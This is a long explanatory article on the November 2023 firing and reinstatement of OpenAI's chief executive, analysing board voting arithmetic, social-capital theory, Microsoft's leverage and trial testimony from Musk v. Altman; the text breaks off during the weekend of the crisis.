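# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis: how relationships and social capital shaped the outcome

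## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who held what power?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. OpenAI's rules entitled them to stay, but they gave up their seats under pressure from employees, investors, Microsoft, and Altman's friends and business contacts, none of whom had a vote. No court or regulator intervened. People still disagree about how much of that pressure came from personal relationships and how much from money, computing power and the board's own mistakes.

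### The structure in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most work, would benefit humanity. The research cost far more than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI added a commercial arm.

By 2023, OpenAI, Inc., a charity with no shareholders, controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the company that built and sold the models. Employees and most investors held their shares through a holding company between the two, while Microsoft held a minority stake in OpenAI Global itself. OpenAI called OpenAI Global a "capped-profit" company because investors could receive no more than a fixed multiple of the money they put in. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so $1 million could return at most $100 million, and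 anything above that went to the charity.

OpenAI's investors had no seats on the board, including Microsoft, which had promised about $10 billion in cash and computing credits in its latest round. The directors had a duty to the charity's mission, not to anyone's financial return, and OpenAI had warned investors in writing that it would be wise to think of their stake as close to a donation. In an ordinary start-up, the biggest investors sit on the board, hear of trouble early and vote on the chief executive. OpenAI's investors had no right to do so, and Microsoft learned of the firing shortly before the public did.

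Six people sat on the board that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

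A few people outside the boardroom mattered as much as those in it. Satya Nadella ran Microsoft. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, became interim chief executive for a weekend. Thrive Capital, a New York investment firm, was about to lead a tender offer that would let employees sell their shares to investors at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, was a friend of Altman's and had no post at OpenAI. Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, also had no post there until the board made him chief executive.

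### From 17 to 22 November

- Friday 17 November: Around noon in San Francisco the board removed Altman on a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. It named Murati interim chief executive and took the chairmanship from Brockman, who quit within hours, as did three senior researchers.
- Saturday 18 November: Investors and Microsoft pressed for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and take him back, and had then let a deadline pass.
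- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. The board turned them down and appointed Shear.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. In the employee letter, which 745 of about 770 staff eventually signed, they threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned; Sutskever signed too, and apologised publicly for his part in the firing.
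- Tuesday 21 November: Talks went on all day. Late in the evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only one of the old directors to stay.
- Wednesday 22 November: Most of the world learned of the deal, which is why some accounts date the return to the 21st and others to the 22nd. The formal handover took another week.

### The arithmetic of the board

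Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of the directors could remove any director at any time without warning or a formal meeting; written consent was enough. A majority meant more than half of the directors in office, so the number of votes needed fell as the board shrank during 2023.

The board had nine directors at the start of the year. The three not yet named were Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who also worked for Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Hoffman and Zilis left in the spring and Hurd in the summer. In November, four of the six remaining directors, Sutskever and the three independents, wanted Altman out.

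| Directors in office | Majority | Four votes enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 9, at the start of 2023 | 5 | No |
| 8, after Hoffman left | 5 | No |
| 7, after Zilis left | 4 | Yes |
| 6, after Hurd left | 4 | Yes |
| 4, after the board removed Altman and Brockman | 3 | Yes |

The step from eight to seven made the firing possible, at least on paper. From that spring the same four people could have removed Altman whenever they agreed to, so the arithmetic explains why they were able to act and not why they acted in November. (It also rests on the assumption that none of the three who left would have joined them. With a single extra vote the four would have had their majority on the full board of nine.)

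Hurd's departure reduced the board from seven members to six, but a majority still required four votes. Without him, the three staff directors could no longer outvote the three independents. From the summer on, the independents could therefore block the appointment of any new director. They still needed a fourth vote to remove anyone, and the only plausible one was Sutskever's.

That dependence ended once the four removed Altman and Brockman, because the board then had only four members and the three independents were a majority. When Sutskever changed sides on the Monday, they still outnumbered him three to one. They could have kept Shear, filled the empty seats with people of their choosing and ignored the letter. Reinstating Altman also took three votes, so even with Sutskever's support, at least two of the independents who had just fired Altman had to agree.

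Still, if one independent director had sided with Sutskever, the board would have split two against two and neither side could have passed anything. No outsider had the legal right to force such a split. Shareholders can vote out the directors of an ordinary company, but this charity had none. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and can take them to court, but that process was too slow to settle the crisis in five days.

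The board therefore conceded without losing its formal authority, the power that bylaws and contracts give. It could decide who was chief executive and who sat on the board, but it could not make 770 people come to work on Monday or make Thrive go ahead with buying their shares.

### Power without a vote

Part of what the board lacked was social capital, which is what a person can get others to do, disclose or risk because of existing relationships, trust and reputation. The sociologist James Coleman gave the idea its classic academic treatment in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988). One of his examples is the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where a merchant will let another merchant examine a bag of stones in private, with no insurance or contract. They can do this because they belong to a close community, often linked by family and religion, and a cheat would lose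 those ties. Coleman's forms of social capital include favours owed, channels of information, and norms that a group enforces on its members. Chesky's help during the OpenAI crisis is a clear example of social capital. He had no duty to Altman and no job at OpenAI to protect, but he spent the weekend helping to plan Altman's return.

Coleman defined social capital by what it enables people to do, and the sociologist Alejandro Portes objected in a 1998 review that this invites circular reasoning. If we infer that someone had social capital because he won, then social capital explains every victory and can never be shown to be wrong. To avoid this, we have to identify the relationship separately from the result, then ask whether the person would have acted the same way without it. That is fairly easy to answer for Chesky, but not for an OpenAI engineer with shares to sell in the tender offer,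 because loyalty to Altman and the value of the shares were both reasons to sign.

A tie is a working or personal relationship between two people. Mark Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) defines a tie's strength as a combination of time spent together, emotional intensity, mutual confidence and favours exchanged. Strong ties involve close and frequent contact, while weak ties are distant or occasional. Altman and Brockman had a strong tie. They had built the company together for eight years, and Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's firing, although the board had asked him to stay.

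Granovetter argued that weak ties are often more useful than strong ones. He asked people near Boston who had recently found a job through a contact how often they had been seeing that person. Of the 54 who answered, about 17% said often, 56% occasionally and 28% rarely. He reasoned that close friends mostly know the same people and hear the same news, while acquaintances move in other circles and bring news from them. In a company of 770, Altman's tie to the typical employee must have been weak in this sense, so close friendship cannot explain why almost all the employees signed a letter asking for him back.

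A broker connects people or groups that otherwise have little direct contact. Ronald Burt's *Structural Holes* (1992) builds a theory around the gaps between such groups, which he calls structural holes. A broker hears things early from both sides and has some control over what passes between them. Burt found the value of a network in these gaps, whereas Coleman found it in closeness, where everyone knows everyone and can hold each other to account. Both kinds of network were present in the OpenAI crisis. The staff worked side by side and could see who had signed, while Nadella carried messages on the Sunday between Altman's side and the board that had stopped trusting Altman. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake, so Nadella was not a neutral go-between.

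An outside option is what a party can fall back on if negotiations fail, and a better one makes the threat to leave more credible. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it, and that this dependence falls as alternatives appear elsewhere. Microsoft's announcement on the Monday gave Altman such an alternative. He would no longer have to look for investors and computers if negotiations failed, and the directors could no longer assume that time was on their side.

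An outside option doesn't have to come from a relationship; a skilled engineer has one in any tight labour market. Altman's came from Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, he had dealt with closely for years. But Microsoft also stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI's researchers scattered. The offer is therefore evidence that both the relationship and money had influence, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

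### The lawsuit, and how far to trust its record

Much of the best evidence about that weekend comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit about a different dispute. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused its leaders of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not control it himself.

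Two of Musk's claims remained by the time of the trial, according to a preview in Fortune (2026). They were breach of charitable trust, roughly the misuse of money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had split the trial into two phases. The jury in the first phase was only advisory, so she would make the final decision on the claims.

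Musk lost on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted their finding and dismissed the claims, AP reported. The jurors ruled only on the three-year time limit for suing, not on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, as Fortune (2026) noted. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026), an AI news site.

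Part of the legal fight continues over competition claims. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, described both sides turning straight after the verdict to a possible second phase on Musk's competition claims. In July, Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that a federal judge in California had issued an order that could bring those claims against OpenAI and Microsoft to a hearing, though they doubted that the claims would get far. A separate suit by Musk's companies, over an alleged scheme by Apple and OpenAI to monopolise the chatbot market, goes to a jury in Texas in March 2027. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service, reported that date in late November in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), and still described the Oakland case as a defeat for Musk. No party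 in these cases is asking a court to decide whether the board was right to fire Altman.

The firing came up in the Oakland trial because it suited Musk's argument. He presented his suit as a response to the same deceptive conduct that, he said, the board had noticed in 2023. His lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's honesty in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. This shaped the record, because lawyers trying to prove that Altman misled his board had more reason to ask what he told the directors than how employees came to sign a letter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the judge made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, so the record may also underrepresent the safety disputes inside OpenAI.

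Nearly every witness also had something to protect. Musk wanted Altman off OpenAI's board. Brockman testified that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. Microsoft was a defendant, which gave Nadella a reason to play down its influence over OpenAI. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the crisis and had their own judgement to defend. By the time Murati and Sutskever testified, each ran an AI company that competed with OpenAI. All of the witnesses were recalling a few busy days from at least two years earlier.

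The testimony is still useful. Witnesses gave it under oath and faced hostile questioning, unlike the people interviewed in 2023. It carries most weight where a witness concedes something awkward or where opponents agree. The private messages are better evidence of what people wanted and knew at the time, because they predate the lawsuit. But the litigants chose which messages to show the court, and phone calls leave no text. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no smoking gun after two weeks of testimony, and quoted the judge's view that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe. The jurors then decided the case on whether Musk had sued in time, so they never had to say whether they believed Altman's or Toner's account of his dealings with the board.

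Journalism is the main source for whatever the trial did not cover, and much of it relies on unnamed people who had taken a side. Some of the coverage was part of the struggle. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Chesky had sent a journalist damaging information about the directors while Altman was trying to return. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the firing and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI released no written report of the findings.

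## How did the board prepare the firing, and whom did it leave out?

Four directors prepared Altman's dismissal in private during the autumn of 2023 and told almost nobody else until the night before. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had been considering it for "at least a year". He objected to the word "planning" because removal "didn't seem feasible" for most of that time. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described it as a year of collecting evidence, but the deposition suggests that he had doubts for a year and then wrote a document when the independent directors asked for one.

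### A majority "not obviously friendly with Sam"

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer, wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for a board that would allow Altman's replacement. When OpenAI's lawyer read him the sentence, Sutskever agreed with it. The lawyer asked what exactly he had been waiting for, and he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said this happened after several directors left in quick succession, but he could not remember which ones.

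He evidently meant Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, and he seems to have taken it for granted that none of the three would have voted against Altman. He may have been wrong about Zilis. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any word to the directors, and that she had raised concerns about Altman herself a couple of times, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). (Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children, so her account calls for some caution.)

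Sutskever could not safely ask a director whether she would vote to remove Altman. Asking would have revealed that he wanted to do it, and a director who liked Altman might have phoned him that evening. A chief executive's friends on the board therefore protect him both by voting for him and by making it risky for anyone to ask how directors would vote. Sutskever went by relationships because they were all he could observe without revealing his intentions.

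The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #12* that Altman blundered badly by letting three allies leave the board without replacing them. Mowshowitz believes the board was right to fire Altman, but this criticism is hard to dispute. Once Hurd had left, Altman no longer had the votes to appoint replacements.

The directors who were not close to Altman were not close to OpenAI either. Sutskever said he had dealt with Toner "not too frequently" in 2023 and with McCauley no more often. He saw McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met, and neither woman came to every meeting in person. He believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. Their distance from Altman made it possible for Sutskever to approach them, but it also left them with few people inside the company to consult or rely on.

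OpenAI's lawyer asked these questions to make the directors look remote, and Sutskever had financial reasons to help OpenAI. He thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, and at the trial he valued his stake in it at about $7 billion, Reuters reported. But he also confirmed that he had accused Altman of lying, which did not help OpenAI, and much of what he conceded about the preparation reflects badly on him.

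### From a phone call to a 52-page memo

By the time Sutskever approached them, the independent directors had a grievance of their own. In the summer of 2023, one director learned by chance that something was odd about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies. After months of unclear answers, the board found out that Altman personally owned the fund. Not long afterwards, Sutskever made a rare call to Toner, according to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, a summary of Hagey's book. He suggested that she talk to Murati but did not tell her what he thought.

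Murati had been unhappy for at least a year. In a document dated 30 September 2022 and apparently shared with Altman, she complained that "constant panic" at the top caused "chaos and churn" and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's account, she also objected that Greg Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her, and continued until she said she would not take her feedback to the board.

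An argument over Toner's seat then brought the directors closer together. In October she published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley also wanted Toner to go, though McCauley had not said so.

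If Hagey is right, the incident shows that Altman normally acted as a broker between his own supervisors. A false report of what McCauley thought could go undetected only while she and Sutskever rarely spoke, and Altman lost his position as broker when the directors began to compare what they knew. Sutskever, who had recently been willing to see Toner leave, was soon working with her to remove Altman.

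The independent directors wanted evidence, and Sutskever recalled that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He answered with a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was "termination". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent it to the board.

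Ilya Sutskever sent his memo on Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors behind the firing signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told her that night. Altman, Brockman, the rest of the management team, the staff, the investors and Microsoft had no warning until the next day.

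### The reasons, and Altman's reply

The board's public statement gave no examples of Altman's lack of candour. Toner later explained in her deposition that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause (Newsday, 2026). McCauley testified to "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior managers. She also said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know, so a board with such doubts can hardly supervise him.

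The complaint closest to OpenAI's mission concerned safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

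Murati also testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said "no", Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and says the company's top lawyer denied having given that advice.

The ChatGPT complaint is easier to prove, but its seriousness is harder to judge. In 2024, Toner said on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* that the board learned of the launch on Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that she made the same claim in testimony. Altman could answer that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, using technology that developers could already buy, and that few people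 in the company expected it to become famous. Failing to tell the board looks worse in hindsight than it did that week, but if Zilis is right, the directors themselves objected to it.

Altman said that his ownership of the $175 million startup fund was temporary and arranged for tax reasons, and that he did not profit from it. Toner objected that he had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the fund. His explanation may be true without answering her objection.

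Altman answered the accusations in court on 12 May 2026. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, blaming part of the trouble on "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, criticised how the board had handled his removal, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

This is a denial of intent, and it could be true even if every incident happened as the directors described. Some people mislead others by telling each person what they want to hear, without planning to deceive anyone. A lack of intent would matter a good deal in judging Altman's character, but less to a director deciding whether to rely on his next report about a safety review.

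David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, supported the directors in principle. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that a board could not accept a false statement about a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. But he relied on facts that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume. His testimony supports the board's right to act if its information was good, and much of that information had come from one person.

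### One source behind two witnesses

Toner testified that two members of Altman's inner management team had brought concerns to the board, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She evidently meant Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The same complaint from both would have looked like strong confirmation to an outside director.

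Sutskever's deposition weakens the evidence in his memo. He said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, including one of texts between Altman and Brockman. He had written in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had more or less fired Brockman, and he didn't check that with Brockman. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

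The memo named people the directors might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder from research, and Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati and could have said what happened there. Sutskever had not interviewed any of them. Doing so "didn't occur to me", he explained, and he did not recall discussing it with the other directors.

Burt calls two contacts in a network redundant when they lead back to the same information, because the second adds little to the first. The independent directors had two informants inside the company, but for much of the memo the two were redundant because their information came from the same source.

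Murati's information may still have been right, and she later repeated some of it under oath. The directors had also seen several of the incidents or could have confirmed them among themselves, so the case did not depend entirely on her.

| Complaint about Altman | How the directors knew | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT's launch | Their own experience | Any director |
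| He overstated the safety approvals for GPT-4 | Toner found out | Toner |
| He did not disclose that he owned the startup fund | A director came across the problem by chance | Any director, once the board had the answer |
| He misreported McCauley's view of Toner | He said it to Sutskever | McCauley |
| He gave Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting accounts of how the company would be run | Sutskever was there | Sutskever and Pachocki |
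| He said lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review | Murati | Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned, whom Sutskever did not ask |
| Y Combinator had pushed him out | Murati, repeating Lightcap | Lightcap, whom Sutskever did not ask |

The evidence in the first five rows alone could reasonably have led a board to lose confidence in its chief executive. An investigator would have tested the claims in the last two rows before anyone relied on them. Sutskever more or less accepted this. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had learned no facts that changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

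The directors knew even less about the staff. Hagey had written that Sutskever expected employees to cheer, but he said in his deposition that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Distance from the staff might explain such a misjudgement by Toner or McCauley, but it is surprising in a co-founder who worked alongside the employees. Secrecy probably contributed, because he could not ask colleagues how they would react to Altman's dismissal without revealing the plan.

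Even a director who knew little about employees' loyalty to Altman could have predicted that they would react strongly, because they had money at stake. The tender offer was close, and the sudden loss of the chief executive put it in doubt.

### Why the directors told almost nobody

On the TED podcast, Toner said the directors were sure that Altman would do everything in his power to undermine the board as soon as he had any inkling of their plan. They therefore told almost no one in advance other than their lawyers. Sutskever had the same fear when he kept his memo from Altman.

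The directors had grounds for secrecy. If Hagey's account is accurate, Altman had already pressed Murati into keeping her complaints from the board and had misquoted one director to help remove another. He also had close ties to the people whose support the directors would most have wanted. If they had told Microsoft or a major investor early, Altman might have heard within the hour, and he could then have lobbied the four directors one at a time. Sutskever, whose vote the independents needed, had known him for eight years.

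The board therefore secured its vote by keeping the plan secret, but this meant that every executive, investor and employee heard the news unprepared, from a board most of them barely knew, just as Altman became free to call them. The directors had spent weeks getting four signatures and had done very little to prepare for what would follow. Wang reported that at the trial Sutskever called the attempt a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a long, desperate throw, so he may never have thought the odds were good.

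### Could they have told more people?

The board probably should not have told Microsoft and the investors days ahead. With so much money at stake, Nadella and Thrive would both have had strong reasons to delay the firing, and neither owed the directors any loyalty. The board could have given Microsoft a proper explanation on the Friday of the firing, when a leak no longer mattered much. That might have softened the shock, but it would not have made Nadella an ally.

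Suspending Altman would have been more promising than firing him. The same four directors could have voted to put him on leave while an outside law firm investigated the complaints. Investigators could have interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon in confidence, and employees could have waited for the findings before taking sides. OpenAI did commission a review by WilmerHale, but only after Altman returned. A suspension might well have failed too. Altman could still have called his friends while on leave, Brockman might still have quit, and the tender offer would have been in danger either way.

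The plan's weakest point was its reliance on Murati. According to Hagey's book, as quoted in Reece (2025), the directors had "banked on" her to calm the employees while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time". Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Self-interest may have coloured both accounts, but they don't contradict each other, because people can complain about a boss at length, and even hand over the evidence, without wanting him sacked or wanting his job.

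The directors seem to have wrongly assumed that Murati would support them because she had told them a great deal in private. Someone who is willing to share information with a board may not be willing to take a risk for it. The directors needed her to defend the decision to her colleagues, but they first raised it with her on the eve of the firing. Within days she was working for Altman's return.

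The board could have asked Murati to be interim CEO a week earlier at little extra risk, because she already knew enough to warn Altman if she wanted to. If she had refused, the board would have discovered the flaw in its plan while it could still postpone the firing. Telling her the date may have been riskier than sharing complaints about Altman, since she might have tried to stop the vote if she wanted him to stay. But in that case she was the wrong person to put in charge of the company, no matter when the board told her.

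Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". Fear of a leak must have added to the hurry. But without involving any outsiders, the directors could have written out their reasons beforehand, with examples, and had them ready for the staff on Friday afternoon.

According to Hagey, the directors stayed vague because they did not want to expose Murati as the source of some of their most detailed evidence. thezvi points out that this cannot explain why they did not tell Murati herself their reasons. It also doesn't explain their silence about the startup fund, the ChatGPT launch or the GPT-4 approvals, because they had not needed her evidence for any of those. Legal caution may account for part of the silence, since a board that publicly accuses its chief executive of misleading it can expect him to threaten legal action. But Toner described the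 fund and the ChatGPT launch on a podcast six months later, when doing so could no longer affect who ran the company.

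## What could Microsoft do without a seat on the board?

Microsoft could not stop the board from firing Altman or order it to take him back. It could offer Altman and his colleagues somewhere else to work, with money, computers and the legal right to keep using most of OpenAI's technology. Contracts gave Microsoft that right no matter who ran OpenAI. But Microsoft backed Altman with all of this over a single weekend, without having heard the directors' reasons. Satya Nadella's long acquaintance with him may help to explain why.

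### What $13 billion bought

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In return it got a capped share of future profits and, under the first deal, approval rights over what an internal OpenAI memo called "Major Decisions". GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, reported that these included changes to the company's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution.

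Major decisions needed the consent of the limited partners, who invested money but did not manage the business. Their votes counted in proportion to their contributions. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so no major decision could pass without its consent. Michael Wetter, who handled corporate deals at Microsoft, acknowledged at the trial that its share of the capital had reached 98% at one point. He also said that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, GeekWire reported.

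Microsoft's veto did not cover a change of chief executive, which the directors could make without its permission. The 2023 contract left the management of the company to the charity, according to Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the outcome of an inquiry the regulator opened three weeks after the firing, and it draws on internal documents from both companies. The regulator also found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the charity's board. Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreements left it out.

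A seat might have made little difference. With a Microsoft director the board would have had seven members, and four votes would still have been a majority. The four could have signed their written consent without telling the seventh member, as they did without telling Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had lost a more useful link in the spring, when Reid Hoffman, who was also a Microsoft director, left OpenAI's board. He would have owed OpenAI confidentiality, but with him on the board the others could hardly have planned the firing without worrying about what Nadella might hear.

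Microsoft had more power over OpenAI's daily work. OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, and it trained its models on supercomputers that Microsoft built. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft could therefore put significant pressure on OpenAI. Nothing in the published decision suggests that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing in November 2023, though the regulator removed confidential passages. Cutting it off would also have hurt Microsoft, which sold products that ran on OpenAI's models.

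Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, except for any artificial general intelligence, though OpenAI could still sell its own products. The California news site Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft had the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI. On the Monday of the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft could carry on alone if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said on her podcast, On With Kara Swisher (2023).

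He wanted to calm Microsoft's customers, and he probably exaggerated. Under oath in 2026, he said that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". It could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. The licence let Microsoft keep using the existing models, but someone still had to develop new ones. A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 had projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, and much of that would have been in doubt if OpenAI's researchers had left for rivals.

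By Emerson's reasoning, each company had power over the other. Both also depended on a few hundred people who were free to resign, many of whom wanted Altman to lead them.

### How Nadella came to know Altman

In December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Nadella wrote to his team to ask whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part, because Amazon's cloud business was among the donors. He approached Altman the next year, and by late August 2016 Altman had negotiated $50 million worth of donated computing over three years. OpenAI's contract with Amazon was about to run out, and Microsoft's managers saw a chance to take a prestigious customer from a competitor.

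Then Microsoft began to turn down OpenAI's requests. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Musk spoke to Nadella about it in June. Altman followed in August, promising "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made the deal a "non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. By January 2018 another executive had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models.

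In March 2018, Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He later testified that he had been thinking of Hoffman. Over dinner with Altman later in 2018, Scott learned that Hoffman, a mutual friend, was investing in the new commercial arm himself and joining the charity's board, which removed that doubt.

Even so, Microsoft did not invest until July 2019, after Scott had compared its systems for training AI with Google's and become "very, very worried". Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to develop its own AI, and Nadella recalled Gates warning him that he would "burn this billion dollars", according to Fortune (2025). Nadella and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's research on language models was more promising than the alternatives.

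From 2016 to 2019, Altman could get Nadella to listen, but he got a large investment only when Microsoft had a business reason to make one. Nadella turned him down in 2017 even though Altman and Musk had both asked directly. This is some of the best evidence against a purely personal explanation of what happened in 2023.

Altman and Nadella became closer after Microsoft invested in OpenAI. In February 2021, while negotiating the next investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and Altman asked whether he had "any preference on when we do it". Two weeks later, Nadella asked how many people had subscribed. Toner and McCauley, by contrast, had received no warning of ChatGPT's launch.

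Nadella told Swisher that he and Altman had worked together closely for four and a half or five years and had become "deep professional partners". He said D'Angelo was the only director he knew. Altman had therefore been the broker between OpenAI's board and its largest investor. After the directors removed him, D'Angelo and Murati were almost the only people left who could explain the decision to Microsoft, and Murati was not convinced by it herself.

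### The first sixty hours

On Friday 17 November, Murati phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". Nadella had no time to object, and nobody gave him a fuller explanation than the one in the public announcement.

Nadella's first response was cautious. In a statement on the day Altman was fired (Microsoft, 2023), he promised customers that nothing would change, pointed to the company's long-term agreement with OpenAI, and said it remained committed "to Mira and the team". He did not mention Altman. If the employees had accepted Murati and she had accepted the board's decision, Microsoft might well have kept to this position.

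People had begun resigning by that night, and Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. At 7:42 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free to talk, and Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. Nadella wrote back, "Call when done. I have one idea."

At 8:25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file the papers as soon as the Washington state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk" (okay).

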